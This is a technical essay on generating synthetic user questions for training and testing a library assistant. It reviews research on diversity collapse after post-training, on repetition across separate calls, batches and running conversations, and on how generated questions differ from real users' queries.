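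The example answers used in fine-tuning also affect variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in meaning across 15 tasks for two versions of Olmo 3. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on answers from two teacher models, and only 4% more at the preference stage. The Instruct version was trained on a broader mix of answers, and lost 38% at fine-tuning and 23% at the preference stage. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that a Tülu model lost variety at both stages. Rater bias may well be one cause of narrow output, but these results make it hard to regard it as the main one.

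Karouzos and colleagues also found that vocabulary can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording could mistake this for an improvement.

Applying any of this to generated questions involves a further guess. When the library asks an assistant to write a patron's question, the question is the assistant's answer, so whatever narrowed its answers could narrow its questions too. But the HelpSteer raters judged how helpful answers were, not how well they imitated library patrons. The argument is weaker still for Magpie, where the model writes the user's turn, because preference training does not reward text in that turn.

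Restoring the base model's variety wouldn't make the questions realistic either, because much of the web text about library questions presumably comes from help pages, which are written in full sentences. Nor would asking for a list. *Verbalized Sampling* derives that, under complete collapse, a request for one item returns the most likely item, while a request for a list gives at best an even spread over the items listed. For the library, an even spread would again give the questions the wrong weights.

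### How a faulty question reaches the student

Developers normally compute the training loss, −log π(y | x), only on the answer y. A fault in the question x can still affect the student in several ways.

One effect of the mismatch is on which inputs the student learns to handle. Training reduces the student's average failure rate over the generated distribution Q, but patrons experience the average over the real distribution P. These averages can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Suppose the generated questions are phrased like real ones, and the student fails on 40% of questions about the ten popular records, on none about the other 190, and on every question that has no record. It then fails on 2% of the generated questions and 30% of the real ones. These failure rates are invented, but they show how a good score on generated test questions could hide a poor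 assistant.

In principle, training on questions in the wrong proportions need not do any harm. A student model flexible enough to learn every answer separately would do best by getting each one right, whether its question made up 5% of the training set or 0.5%. Real student models have limited capacity and see a limited number of examples, so the proportions probably matter, but how much is an empirical question. The effect of missing questions depends on the student's earlier training and how well it generalises. Even with no examples about laptop repair, a strong model may correctly answer that the library doesn't offer it.

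The student can also tie its behaviour to the wrong cue. Suppose every generated question about fines is a courteous full sentence with a patient, careful answer. A student that responds patiently to questions about fines would therefore have the same training loss as one that responds patiently to courteous sentences. They would behave differently only when a patron types something like "why do i owe £4". We cannot derive from this which of the two students training would actually produce.

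Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, show that models can learn such a cue. They fine-tuned Olmo 2 models on facts, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. Accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.94 with the usual pattern, but fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 when the same facts were requested in a pattern from another subject area. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time.

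The researchers built a perfect link between subject and pattern into this data, whereas the links in ordinary training sets are looser. In tests of existing models on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, using another task's pattern lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model by 15 points but that of Llama 4 Maverick by only three. A generator that phrases its questions uniformly could create such links by accident. If every ethical dilemma in a training set were a tidy message of 200 words, a student model might respond less carefully to a dilemma written in one sloppy line.

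Finally, answers often repeat the question. A reply that begins "To renew your item by telephone" contains the generator's wording, and those words do count towards the loss. Whenever an answer copies the question, the formula therefore implies that the student learns to write some of the generator's phrases, even though it never learns to predict the question. How much this changes an assistant's style is uncertain, but it presumably depends on how often answers restate the question.

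### Training on the user's words as well

A developer can instead include the user's message in the loss, by adding −log π(x) for the question to the loss for the answer. The student then learns to write the questions as well as answer them. Minimising this extra term pushes the student's distribution of questions towards that of the training set. If a model generated the questions, that distribution is Q, with its wrong weights, uniform phrasing and gaps. This may matter little if the student only answers questions, but it matters if the developer later uses the student to generate them, because the errors could carry over into the next set.

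Leaving the question out of the loss still changes how the student models questions. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that training on answers alone lowered the probability that models gave to the questions, while the probability of the answers barely changed in most of the models they examined. The resulting models were often more sensitive to rewording than models trained with other weightings. Computing the loss only on the questions often made a base model better at following instructions, so the questions themselves carry useful information.

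Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on the question and the answer in the training loss. The usual method, which counts only the answer, never gave the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This gain is probably overstated, because they chose the best of 35 settings for each model and dataset using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain. Full weight on both the question and the answer was best in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a single comparison with 30,000 synthetic examples, in which counting the questions raised the average score from 38.7 to 39.4, too small a difference to be strong evidence.

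Training on the user's words is easier to justify when real users wrote them and the aim is to build a better generator, because the same term then pushes the model towards P. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's collision probability differs from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that closely matches users' questions must therefore have about the right amount of variety, though having the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee a close match.

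Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on human survey answers and on human solutions to programming problems. Before this training, three of the four varied too little on the surveys, with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied too much. Training on human data moved the median ratios towards 1 from both sides. The experiments did not include chat messages, but the bound applies to any kind of text.

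Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) apply the idea to chat by training models specifically to write users' turns. They report that ordinary assistants imitate users poorly, and that stronger assistants are worse at it than weaker ones. If that holds for single questions too, switching to a stronger assistant as the generator may produce questions that are better written but less like those of real users. The library would still need real messages to train a better generator, and it has none at the start.

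## Experiments on repetition in separate calls, batches and one running conversation

Most researchers who have measured how often models repeat themselves in separate calls, batches and running conversations used tasks other than writing users' questions, such as translating sentences or naming places. The library can still learn from their results, but how much depends on how closely each task resembles its own.

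### Separate calls

Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science 200 times, clearing the context after each reply. They compared the 250 questions from the last 50 replies with the 250 from the first 50. About 34% of the late questions were near-duplicates of an early one, defined as having a cosine similarity above 0.85. The share was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run.

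Every call starts with the same empty context, so the 200th reply comes from the same distribution as the first. Later questions repeat earlier ones more often only because there are more earlier questions to repeat, although Lingo and Chhajer describe this as a progressive loss of diversity. By the formula for distinct types, a generator that drew evenly from about 600 exam questions would also reach 34%, and one that drew evenly from about 6,000 packaging ideas would reach 4%. These equivalents are rough because no real generator draws evenly. Teachers who wrote 1,000 questions on a beginners' syllabus would presumably repeat one another too, since the syllabus is narrow. Without a set written by teachers, it is hard to tell how much of the 34% is a fault in the model.

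To reduce the repetition, Lingo and Chhajer added a filter, a memory and a changing prompt. For the filter, the generator estimates the chance that another model would produce the same idea, and a program discards any idea at 10% or above. It discards a smart water bottle (45%) but keeps a shipping container with walls of compressed farm waste (3%). The memory stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects a new one if its similarity to any stored idea exceeds 0.85. A program also rewrites the prompt before each call. The new prompt lists the ten latest accepted ideas as ones to avoid, adds five from the most crowded areas, and gives the number of ideas in each category. It also includes one of four rotating instructions, such as filling the emptiest categories or meeting an extreme constraint.

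They tested these parts separately and together, on packaging ideas only:

| Added to the separate calls | Runs | Late ideas that near-duplicate early ones | Clusters of similar ideas after 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5.6% | 2, 14 and 17 |
| Filter | 2 | 3.2% | 14 (one run) |
| Changing prompt | 1 | 2.8% | 17 |
| Memory | 1 | 0% | 9 |
| Filter and memory | 3 | 0% | 2 (one run) |
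| Memory and changing prompt | 1 | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 3 | 0% | 17, 18 and 18 |

The zeros are almost automatic, because the memory rejects ideas at the same threshold that the score uses to count near-duplicates. The score also depends heavily on the embedding model. Lingo and Chhajer used a different embedding model to rescore one run that had none of the additions, and its near-duplicates fell from 4% to 0.8%. The cluster counts are no more reliable, since reducing the minimum cluster size from five ideas to three gave the plain runs more clusters than the full system.

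The share of candidates that the memory rejected is more informative. For exam questions, it rejected 15.5% when the prompt stayed the same and 8.1% when the prompt changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on packaging ideas, the share fell from 30.1% to 11.0%. The changing prompt therefore seems to have made the generator write fewer near-duplicates. However, it both added some of the earlier output to the context and varied the instructions, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

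The filter looks like a bad idea for users' questions. It would have rejected 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas generated without it, and 826 of those 852 were not near-duplicates of earlier ideas. It mostly removes obvious ideas, whether or not they are repeated. This may suit a search for inventions, but users' questions should include obvious ones, such as a library patron asking when the library closes.

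Separate calls can produce varied answers without any memory of earlier calls. Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *GenQA*, asked Gemini 1.0 Pro 1,000 times for a random colour and got only 33 different answers. They then asked for a numbered list of 100 colours, followed by the colour at a position that a program picked at random for each call. This produced 383 different colours. Adding a second list, of 100 variants of the chosen colour, raised the number to 782. Each call still started with an empty context, but the model wrote a long list before answering, and a program chose the position of the answer.

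Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to questions. They generated 3,000 questions with each of five prompts and measured how similar each question was to its nearest neighbour. A plain request for a random complex question gave many duplicates. The two most varied sets came from prompts in which the model listed subtopics and a program picked one by number. Questions were less varied when the model chose from its own list, perhaps because a model's "random" choices are predictable. Ending the prompt with a phrase such as "Be weird" or "Don't ask the first thing you think of" increased variety in most parts of the dataset.

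The library wouldn't want some of this variety. The best prompts asked for long questions that only an expert in the subtopic could answer. Picking at random from a list of services would also produce questions in the wrong proportions. Chen and colleagues did find that a Llama 3 model trained on part of their dataset scored higher on chat benchmarks than one trained on a similar amount of UltraChat. But the two datasets differ in both questions and answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them raised the scores.

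### Batches

*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) compared generating one software requirement per prompt with generating twenty. A software requirement is a sentence stating what a system must do. GPT-4.1-nano wrote 500 requirements for each label in four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a requirement concerns security. With twenty per prompt, repeated three-word phrases fell by 25–28%, and the average similarity between requirements fell by 22–28%.

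They then trained classifiers only on the generated requirements and tested them on real ones. The table gives the average F1 score over five training runs. F1 falls when a classifier applies a label wrongly or misses one, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | One requirement per prompt | Twenty per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 0.325 | 0.763 |
| Quality requirement or not | 0.430 | 0.590 |
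| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 |

The gain on functional requirements is much less certain than the security result, because the scores with twenty requirements per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. Requests for one requirement and requests for several also used different prompt templates, so batch size may not explain the whole difference. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also had a model revise the prompt to make the requirements as different in meaning as possible. The wording became more varied on all four tasks, but the effect on the classifiers depended on the task, so further gains in diversity won't necessarily help the student.

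Batches do not stop repetition between replies. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 name districts in China until they had 500 names. With one name per call, only 11 of the 500 were distinct. Five per call gave 22 distinct names and ten per call gave 80. Even at ten per call, 84% of the names were repeats. Each reply added fewer than two new names on average, because its context did not include the names from the other 49 replies. The library would have the same problem with overlapping records.

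A batch can be too large. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the rater explanation for narrow output, noticed that quality fell when they requested too many items in one call. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for varied creative writing and uses lists as a baseline, reports that the number of items per list was critical to how well the lists worked.

The amount of source material in the prompt also matters. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) describes a pipeline that writes users' questions for very long artificial conversations. When the prompt contained a whole section of the conversation plan, the questions tended to be repetitive or poor, so the developers split the plan into smaller pieces. The paper gives no figures for this, but it is one of the few observations specifically about users' questions. It suggests that a batch of twenty questions about one record could turn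 out quite differently from a batch with one question about each of twenty records. The first batch may exhaust what there is to ask about the record, and the second may repeat the same shallow question for every record.

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' own method, is a variation on the batch in which the prompt requests five responses and a probability for each. On poems, stories and jokes, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one item at a time. In a simulated conversation about giving to charity, the method brought the amounts that models donated closer to the amounts people gave. When the researchers asked for US states one at a time, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet assigned to the states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection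 of web text.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested whether requesting probabilities adds anything to requesting an ordinary list, which these comparisons with single requests don't show. It used simple questions with many correct answers, and tried two models with the instructions in two different places in the prompt. When the models could give up to 100 answers, requesting probabilities increased coverage of the correct answers by one to six percentage points in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, it reduced coverage by almost six points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from requesting several answers together.

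### A running conversation over the records

In a running conversation, the generator's context holds every earlier record and question as well as the new record. Let rₜ be the record at turn t and qₜ the questions about it. With a separate call for each record, the generator draws from

qₜ ~ π(q | rₜ)

In a running conversation it draws from

qₜ ~ π(q | r₁, q₁, r₂, q₂, …, rₜ)

The extra context costs money. If each record takes 150 tokens and its five questions take 100, the context grows to about 50,000 tokens by the last of 200 records. Over the whole conversation, the model processes about 5 million input tokens, compared with 30,000 for 200 separate requests, not counting the instructions.

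In return, the generator can avoid earlier questions because they are in its context. Developers usually ask for this explicitly. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), the prompt for a multi-turn baseline requires each response to be "substantively different from every response already given". Even without that instruction, exact copies would probably become less likely, because lists in training text rarely repeat an item.

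But the earlier questions also act as examples. Language models tend to continue patterns, which is why developers put sample outputs in a prompt to get a particular format. After twenty questions that begin "How do I", the twenty-first is likely to begin that way too. Telling the model not to repeat a question doesn't prevent this, because a different question can have the same opening.

The following invented conversation has three records and two questions about each.

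| Turn and record | Question | Compared with the earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Renewals | "How do I renew a book online?" | None yet |
| 1. Renewals | "How do I renew if someone has reserved my book?" | Repeated opening, new need |
| 2. Reservations | "How do I reserve a book that is out on loan?" | Repeated opening, new need |
| 2. Reservations | "Can I keep my book longer if another reader is waiting for it?" | Paraphrase of the second question |
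| 3. Home delivery | "How do I sign up for home delivery?" | Repeated opening, new need |
| 3. Home delivery | "mum cant get out any more, can i choose books for her" | New opening, new need |

No question appears twice, so a program that removes exact duplicates would keep all six. But two of them express the same need in different words, and four begin with "how do I". An embedding model would probably detect the paraphrase, even though the two questions share only the words "I", "if", "my" and "book". It wouldn't detect the repeated openings, because those questions differ in meaning. To find them, the library would have to count how many questions start with the same few words. It would also need some real messages for comparison, since patrons often begin with "how do I" too.

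The paraphrase arose because the two records overlap, and separate calls could easily have produced it too. In a running conversation, the generator can at least detect the overlap. Most of the evidence on how often models do this comes from other tasks.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate calls with a list in one reply and with a sequence in which each response has the earlier ones in context. For the same number of responses, the list and the sequence both gave more variety than separate calls, at similar quality. This supports the idea that having earlier output in context increases variety, but it doesn't show what happens over a long conversation.

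In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models translate English sentences into six languages, up to 30 times each. The attempts were either separate calls or turns in one conversation, with the prompt "Please translate again for a better version" before each new attempt. For Qwen3-32B, they report that about 90% of second attempts in separate calls repeated the first exactly, while second attempts in a conversation almost never did. In later rounds, however, the conversations repeated earlier translations more often than the separate calls did.

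Wu and colleagues reduced this late repetition by keeping only the first translation and the most recent ones in the context. The best translations were also usually better than with the full history. Human judges found that after 30 rounds, the best translations from the conversations were more fluent than those from separate calls but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original sentence may lose influence as the context fills up with attempts.

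A sentence has a limited number of good translations, and the source never changes, so a model that keeps translating it will eventually run out. In question writing, the library adds a new record at every turn, so the generator has something new to write about and exact repeats should increase more slowly, if at all. The translation prompt also asked for a better translation rather than a different one. The study counted only exact matches, so it can't show whether the other translations had settled into a template.

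Shortening the history also suits the library less than it suits a translator. If the context contains only the last five records and their questions, the generator can't avoid repeating a question it wrote fifty records earlier. Searching all the earlier questions and adding the most similar ones to the prompt would keep the context short without this problem. The changing prompt that Lingo and Chhajer tested on exam questions partly does this.

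Zhang and colleagues included a multi-turn baseline in which they asked, for example, for a joke about coffee and then for another at each later turn. Verbalized sampling gave more varied results than the baselines on poems, stories and jokes. They also combined verbalized sampling with the multi-turn format by asking for five more responses with probabilities at each turn, and on poems this was among the best methods at balancing diversity with quality. As in the translation study, every turn repeated the same request, and none of these tests introduced a new document partway through.

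*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on users' messages. Its generator writes requests to an assistant that can call software functions, such as looking up a share price. The prompt includes earlier requests, or a sample of them when there are many, and an instruction to write one with a different structure. The generator writes several candidates, a program scores how much variety each would add to the set, and a model uses the scores to improve the instructions for the next round. The resulting 1,793 examples were more varied than two published datasets on most measures, and about as many were correct. But the pipeline also selects the most varied candidates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the earlier requests in the prompt contributed.

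A prompt can also include earlier output as an example. In *ConvoGen*, Gody, Goudy and Tawfik (2025) generate conversations between invented people, setting up each one with a prompt that contains one example. They noticed that a fixed example led to very similar conversations, so they replaced it with examples that the generator had written in previous runs. In their main comparison, which kept the characters the same, a score for varied vocabulary rose from 80.1 to 84.4. In another comparison, with characters that the model invented, the score fell slightly. The score is computed within each conversation, so it can't show whether the conversations became less like one another. Real conversations in three human datasets scored between 50 and 63, so a higher score may even mean that the generated ones were less realistic.

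The library needs a comparison of separate calls, batches and a running conversation that uses the same records, generator and instructions for each, and counts near-duplicates, repeated openings and how many needs the questions cover. No published experiment appears to have done this. The nearest substitute is the exam-question result, which suggests that a generator writes fewer near-duplicates when its prompt includes some of its earlier questions. However, each of the two conditions was run only once, and their instructions also differed. There is no good evidence on whether a running conversation leads the generator to settle into a template over 200 records, or on how much the order of the records matters.

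The library could also go through its records in one conversation to list patrons' needs, then write each message in a separate call. The list would help to avoid overlapping needs, and each writing call would contain no earlier messages to copy wording from. However, a generator that tends to use one opening could still repeat it in every call. Kang and Zhang divide the work this way for reasoning problems, partly because later solutions in a long shared context tend to reuse steps from earlier ones. Their model lists short sketches of different approaches, with the earlier sketches in context, then expands each sketch separately. *Gacha Decoding* similarly settles the main choices for a creative task over several turns, then writes the finished text in a fresh context.

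### Questions that combine several records

So far each question has come from one record. Some real questions involve two, such as when a patron wants to renew books that a volunteer delivered to her mother. Pairing records also gives a generator many more possible subjects, since 200 records make 19,900 pairs.

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, compared three ways of writing mathematics questions from about 520,000 web documents. The first and simplest extracts any questions already in a document and adds new ones inspired by it. In the second, the generator lists the document's topics and concepts, then combines some of them into a question. The third draws concepts from many documents. A program links concepts that occur in the same document and follows these links at random to collect related concepts. It then finds the two documents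 that best match these concepts, and the generator uses both to write questions.

The first two methods produced five questions per document, or about 2.6 million each. Removing duplicates and questions that overlapped with the test benchmarks left about 2.3 million from the simplest method, but still roughly 2.6 million from recombining concepts. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to duplicates among the extracted questions. They also generated 50 questions from each of 2,000 documents and found that recombining concepts made questions about the same document less similar. They didn't include the two-document method in that test, so it is unclear how much variety the second document adds.

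Students trained on the two-document questions had the highest average scores on mathematics benchmarks, by a small margin. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 37.8 with the simplest method, 39.6 with recombined concepts and 40.3 with two documents. A 1-billion-parameter model did worse with recombined concepts than with the simplest method. The median two-document question was also two and a half times as long as the median question from the simplest method. The extra length may be fine for mathematics problems, but a library patron is unlikely to write a long message just because the answer is in two records.

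The records also have to belong together. If a random pair combined the map catalogue with the rules on dogs, the generator would have to invent a patron who cares about both. *RAG-DIVE* (2026), a method for testing assistants that search documents, identifies this as the main difficulty in extending its questions to several passages, since arbitrary passages would make a conversation unnatural. Greenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with requests that involve several functions. When they diversified the details for every function, diversity scores rose but too many combinations were implausible, so they diversified only one function per request and had the model choose the other details to fit.

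The library could find sensible pairs by linking records that mention the same service, similar to the links Qin and colleagues use. This would pair renewals with reservations, but it might miss topics that are connected only by a patron's circumstances. For example, a patron might need to print a form before the last bus home, but the records on printing and the bus timetable may have no words in common.

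### When the product is a dialogue

If the library wants whole dialogues, some repetition of subject is correct. For example, a patron might ask about home delivery and then ask what it costs. It is a fault if the second message names the service in full, as if the first had never been sent.

Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *ChatQA*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write dialogues from 7,000 web documents, each dialogue in a single reply, and found that the follow-up questions lacked pronouns and other words that refer back. They added a second prompt asking the model to revise each dialogue to include them. In one example they gave the model, "Are there any other uses for adobo sauce?" becomes "Are there any other uses for it?" They don't report how often the fault occurred. The revision makes a dialogue read more naturally, but it doesn't change which questions the user asks or their order.

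The second pass could also go too far if every message depends on the one before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify users' later messages in real chatbot conversations, and 36.4% were new requests that made sense by themselves. People discussing a single document may change the subject less often, so that figure isn't a target for the library. But a set of dialogues in which nobody ever changes the subject would probably be unrealistic.

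The prompt in *ConsistentChat* (2025) asks for six to eight user messages about a topic in one reply. It allows short sentences with missing subjects, which might make a second pass unnecessary. But generating the messages together has another drawback, because the model writes them all before any answers exist. A simulated patron can ask how to renew by telephone and then ask about fines, but can't object that the assistant gave the wrong number.

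Writing each message after the previous answer allows such reactions but doesn't guarantee them. *RAG-DIVE* generates its dialogues this way, and its users still produced only simple follow-ups. Cutting the assistant's history to the last three turns made its answers no worse, which the researchers attribute to these simple follow-ups. Tests built from such dialogues could therefore miss that an assistant forgets what a patron wrote ten messages earlier.

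## Generated questions compared with real ones

The experiments on repetition mostly compared generated questions with one another. Checking whether generated questions resemble what people ask requires real questions on the same subject, which few researchers have collected. Most of those who did were testing search systems, so much of the evidence concerns search queries.

### Students' questions and generated ones

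*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) makes the fullest comparison. Kucia and Gawlik were building a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages and documents of a university faculty in Warsaw. They generated questions with the default interface of Gemini Notebook, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. They collected real questions by surveying students about what they had recently needed to know about their studies. After removing duplicates, they had 322 real questions from 89 students.

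| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Mean length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | None | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Sources the questions draw on | 165 | 53 |
| No single fixed page to answer from | 0% | 49% |

The generated questions were full sentences, such as one asking which administrative conditions students must meet before registering for another semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?" If one question is picked at random from each set, the generated one is longer about 96% of the time, counting ties as half.

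All three errors in the formula for P(x) − Q(x) appear here. The weights are wrong, since internships get more than four times the share that students gave them and class schedules get less than a third of theirs. The phrasing is too long and complete, and there are no questions about the academic calendar.

The 49% is harder to interpret. It is the share of students' questions that the annotators could not trace to a single page, because the answer depended on the student's circumstances or on live data, or because the question was too vague. A generator working from fixed pages is unlikely to write the first two kinds, so they belong to the missing mass. But it could have written a vague question such as "Timetable?" from the timetable page, and did not. Kucia and Gawlik give one figure for all three kinds, so the share of needs that the pages cannot meet may be well below half.

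The numbers of sources, however, exaggerate the gap, because only 165 of the students' questions have an identifiable source, compared with all 1,851 generated ones. By the formula for distinct types, 165 questions would reach only about 104 of 165 sources if each source were equally likely. The students' questions reach 53, about half that number, because they are concentrated on a few pages. The academic calendar page answers 25% of the traceable questions, and the top three pages answer 44%, compared with 15% for the top three in the generated set.

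### Why more questions did not close the gap

Generating more questions costs little, but it may not make a set's mix of topics more realistic. Kucia and Gawlik tested whether size mattered by drawing 1,000 random subsamples of 165 questions from the generated set. On average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a subsample's mix of topics and the full set's was only 0.016, compared with 0.203 between the full set and the students' questions. A set of 165 generated questions therefore had almost the same mix as a set eleven times larger, and both were far from the students' mix.

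The subsamples also covered 93% of the topics in the full set. After that, further questions mostly added new pages on the same topics. In the earlier notation, drawing more questions from Q makes the estimate of Q more accurate but does not bring Q closer to P. If the library asked for ten questions per record instead of five, the same share of them would still be about opening hours.

The study has several limits. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot, so the real gap in length could be smaller. Each student supplied between three and four questions on average, so the 322 questions are not independent. Removing duplicates probably made the students' questions look less concentrated than real traffic. Nobody asked Gemini Notebook for short questions or a realistic mix of topics, so the results reflect its default settings, and a careful prompt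 might produce more realistic ones.

### Queries from a search log

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) avoid the problem with surveys by taking 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish national encyclopedia, which they compare with three generated sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the encyclopedia's articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, produced the other two by rewriting each of those questions as a string of keywords and as a natural question.

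| | Real queries | GPT-5.2 | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word only | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Sixteen words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |
| Distance from the real mix of lengths | 0 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The last row is the total variation distance over five length bands. GPT-5.2 did badly even though its prompt included real queries as style examples. The prompt also asked for particular structures, such as comparisons and yes-or-no questions, which may have conflicted with the examples. The keyword set has nearly the right mean length but too little spread, because it has hardly any of the single words or occasional long sentences that real users typed.

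The generated keywords were a poor substitute for real queries, even though their length was roughly right. Hussain and Nielbo used all four sets to compare search methods. Hybrid search looks for matching words and similar meanings. HyDE has a model write an imaginary answer, then searches for articles that resemble it, and in their system it took 2.6 times as long as hybrid search. On the generated keywords, the share of queries for which HyDE found sources was 32.9 percentage points higher than for hybrid search. On real queries, it was 14.2 points higher. A developer who tested only on the generated keywords would have thought HyDE's lead was more than twice as large as it was on real queries.

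Wording probably explains part of the gap. Many real queries name a topic, such as "Human anatomy", and matching words is enough to find the article. The generated keywords describe an article's contents, as in "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". The real and generated queries presumably also concern different articles, so the choice of subjects may explain some of the gap too.

Hussain and Nielbo draw a starker contrast, writing that generated queries suggest a need for model-assisted search in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real queries. These two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. Hybrid search found sources for at least 62% of the queries in every generated set, so by the same rule no set would need model-assisted search for more than about 38%. The generated queries were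 still misleading, but by much less than the 90% figure suggests.

A smaller comparison uses queries from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search systems. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 5.8 words for 51 real queries and 10.7 for 18 that GPT-4 wrote. Another 13 queries, from a much smaller model (a version of T5 trained on real search queries), averaged 5.7 words. This fits the earlier argument for training a generator on users' own words, although 13 queries are very few, and they had passed a check in which experts kept only 31 of 97 generated queries.

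Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, counted the words in the same queries. "What" was the most common word in the real queries, at 7.1% of all words. It made up 3.7% of the words in the generated queries, where "the" was the most common. People seem to ask for a fact directly, while the models write fuller phrases.

### Whether unrealistic questions spoil a test

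Unrealistic questions can still be good enough for choosing between systems. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues ranked 31 search systems twice, first by their scores on the real queries and then by their scores on the generated ones. The rank correlation was 0.82, so about 91% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. The systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, so those scores would have overstated how well the systems worked.

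This agreement depended on how relevance was judged as well as on the queries. In the main comparison, experts judged which passages were relevant to each query. When the researchers instead counted only the passage from which a model had written the query as relevant, the correlation fell to 0.16. The queries were the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the change in which passages counted as relevant. A developer who assumes that the only right source for a question is the record it was written from could make the same mistake.

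van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found a mixed picture on four datasets. Generated questions and answers ranked different search settings reliably, but they did not consistently rank the models that wrote the final answers. The researchers suggest that the generated tasks differed from the human ones and that the style of the material favoured some models.

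The test of the Warsaw chatbot failed in both respects. The chatbot's best search method found the right page among its top five results for 90% of the generated questions but only 53% of the students' questions. Always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, though those pages could be identified only in hindsight. On the students' 165 questions, the method that came first on the generated ones finished three questions behind a simpler method, which is effectively a tie, and took 1.7 times as long.

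For training, a correct ranking is no defence, because the student learns from the questions themselves.

### Answers that leak into questions

A generator that writes questions from a record has already read the answer that a real patron would be asking for. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, studied how such knowledge gets into a query. They used a public collection in which crowdworkers read a short story about somebody who needs information, then wrote the search they would make. In one story, a friend who visited the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak is worried about their health. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The searcher would expect to learn the medical name from the results.

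The researchers had eight models write 77,004 queries for 100 of these stories. A program flagged concepts that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from both the story and every query people had written for it. Excluding very general terms, it flagged 7.40% of the concepts, and 97 of the 100 topics had at least one flagged concept.

Three people then checked 220 of the flagged concepts and judged that a typical searcher would have had to research 45.5% of them. A looser definition, which also counts concepts a searcher could know only from personal experience, raises the precision to 68.2%. Most of the rest were common knowledge that nobody had typed, and some were in the story after all. On the strict definition, the leaked share is therefore probably closer to 3% of concepts than to 7%.

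The method also cannot find leaks in human queries, because it never flags a concept that a person used. The 7.40% is therefore not the difference between the rates for generated and human queries. A larger group of crowdworkers might also have used some of the flagged terms.

With a plain prompt, 33.5% of queries contained a flagged concept. Telling the model to avoid anything the story didn't support, with an example, reduced this to 20.7%, while asking it to write as an expert raised it to 41.5%. Generating several hundred candidates per topic and picking the one with the fewest flagged concepts worked better, producing a query with none for 99 of the 100 topics.

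The library could not copy that filter, because it relies on about a hundred human queries per topic. Asking a model to judge what patrons know would also be risky. When six models classified concepts that people had marked as needing research, they labelled 16% to 32% of them common knowledge.

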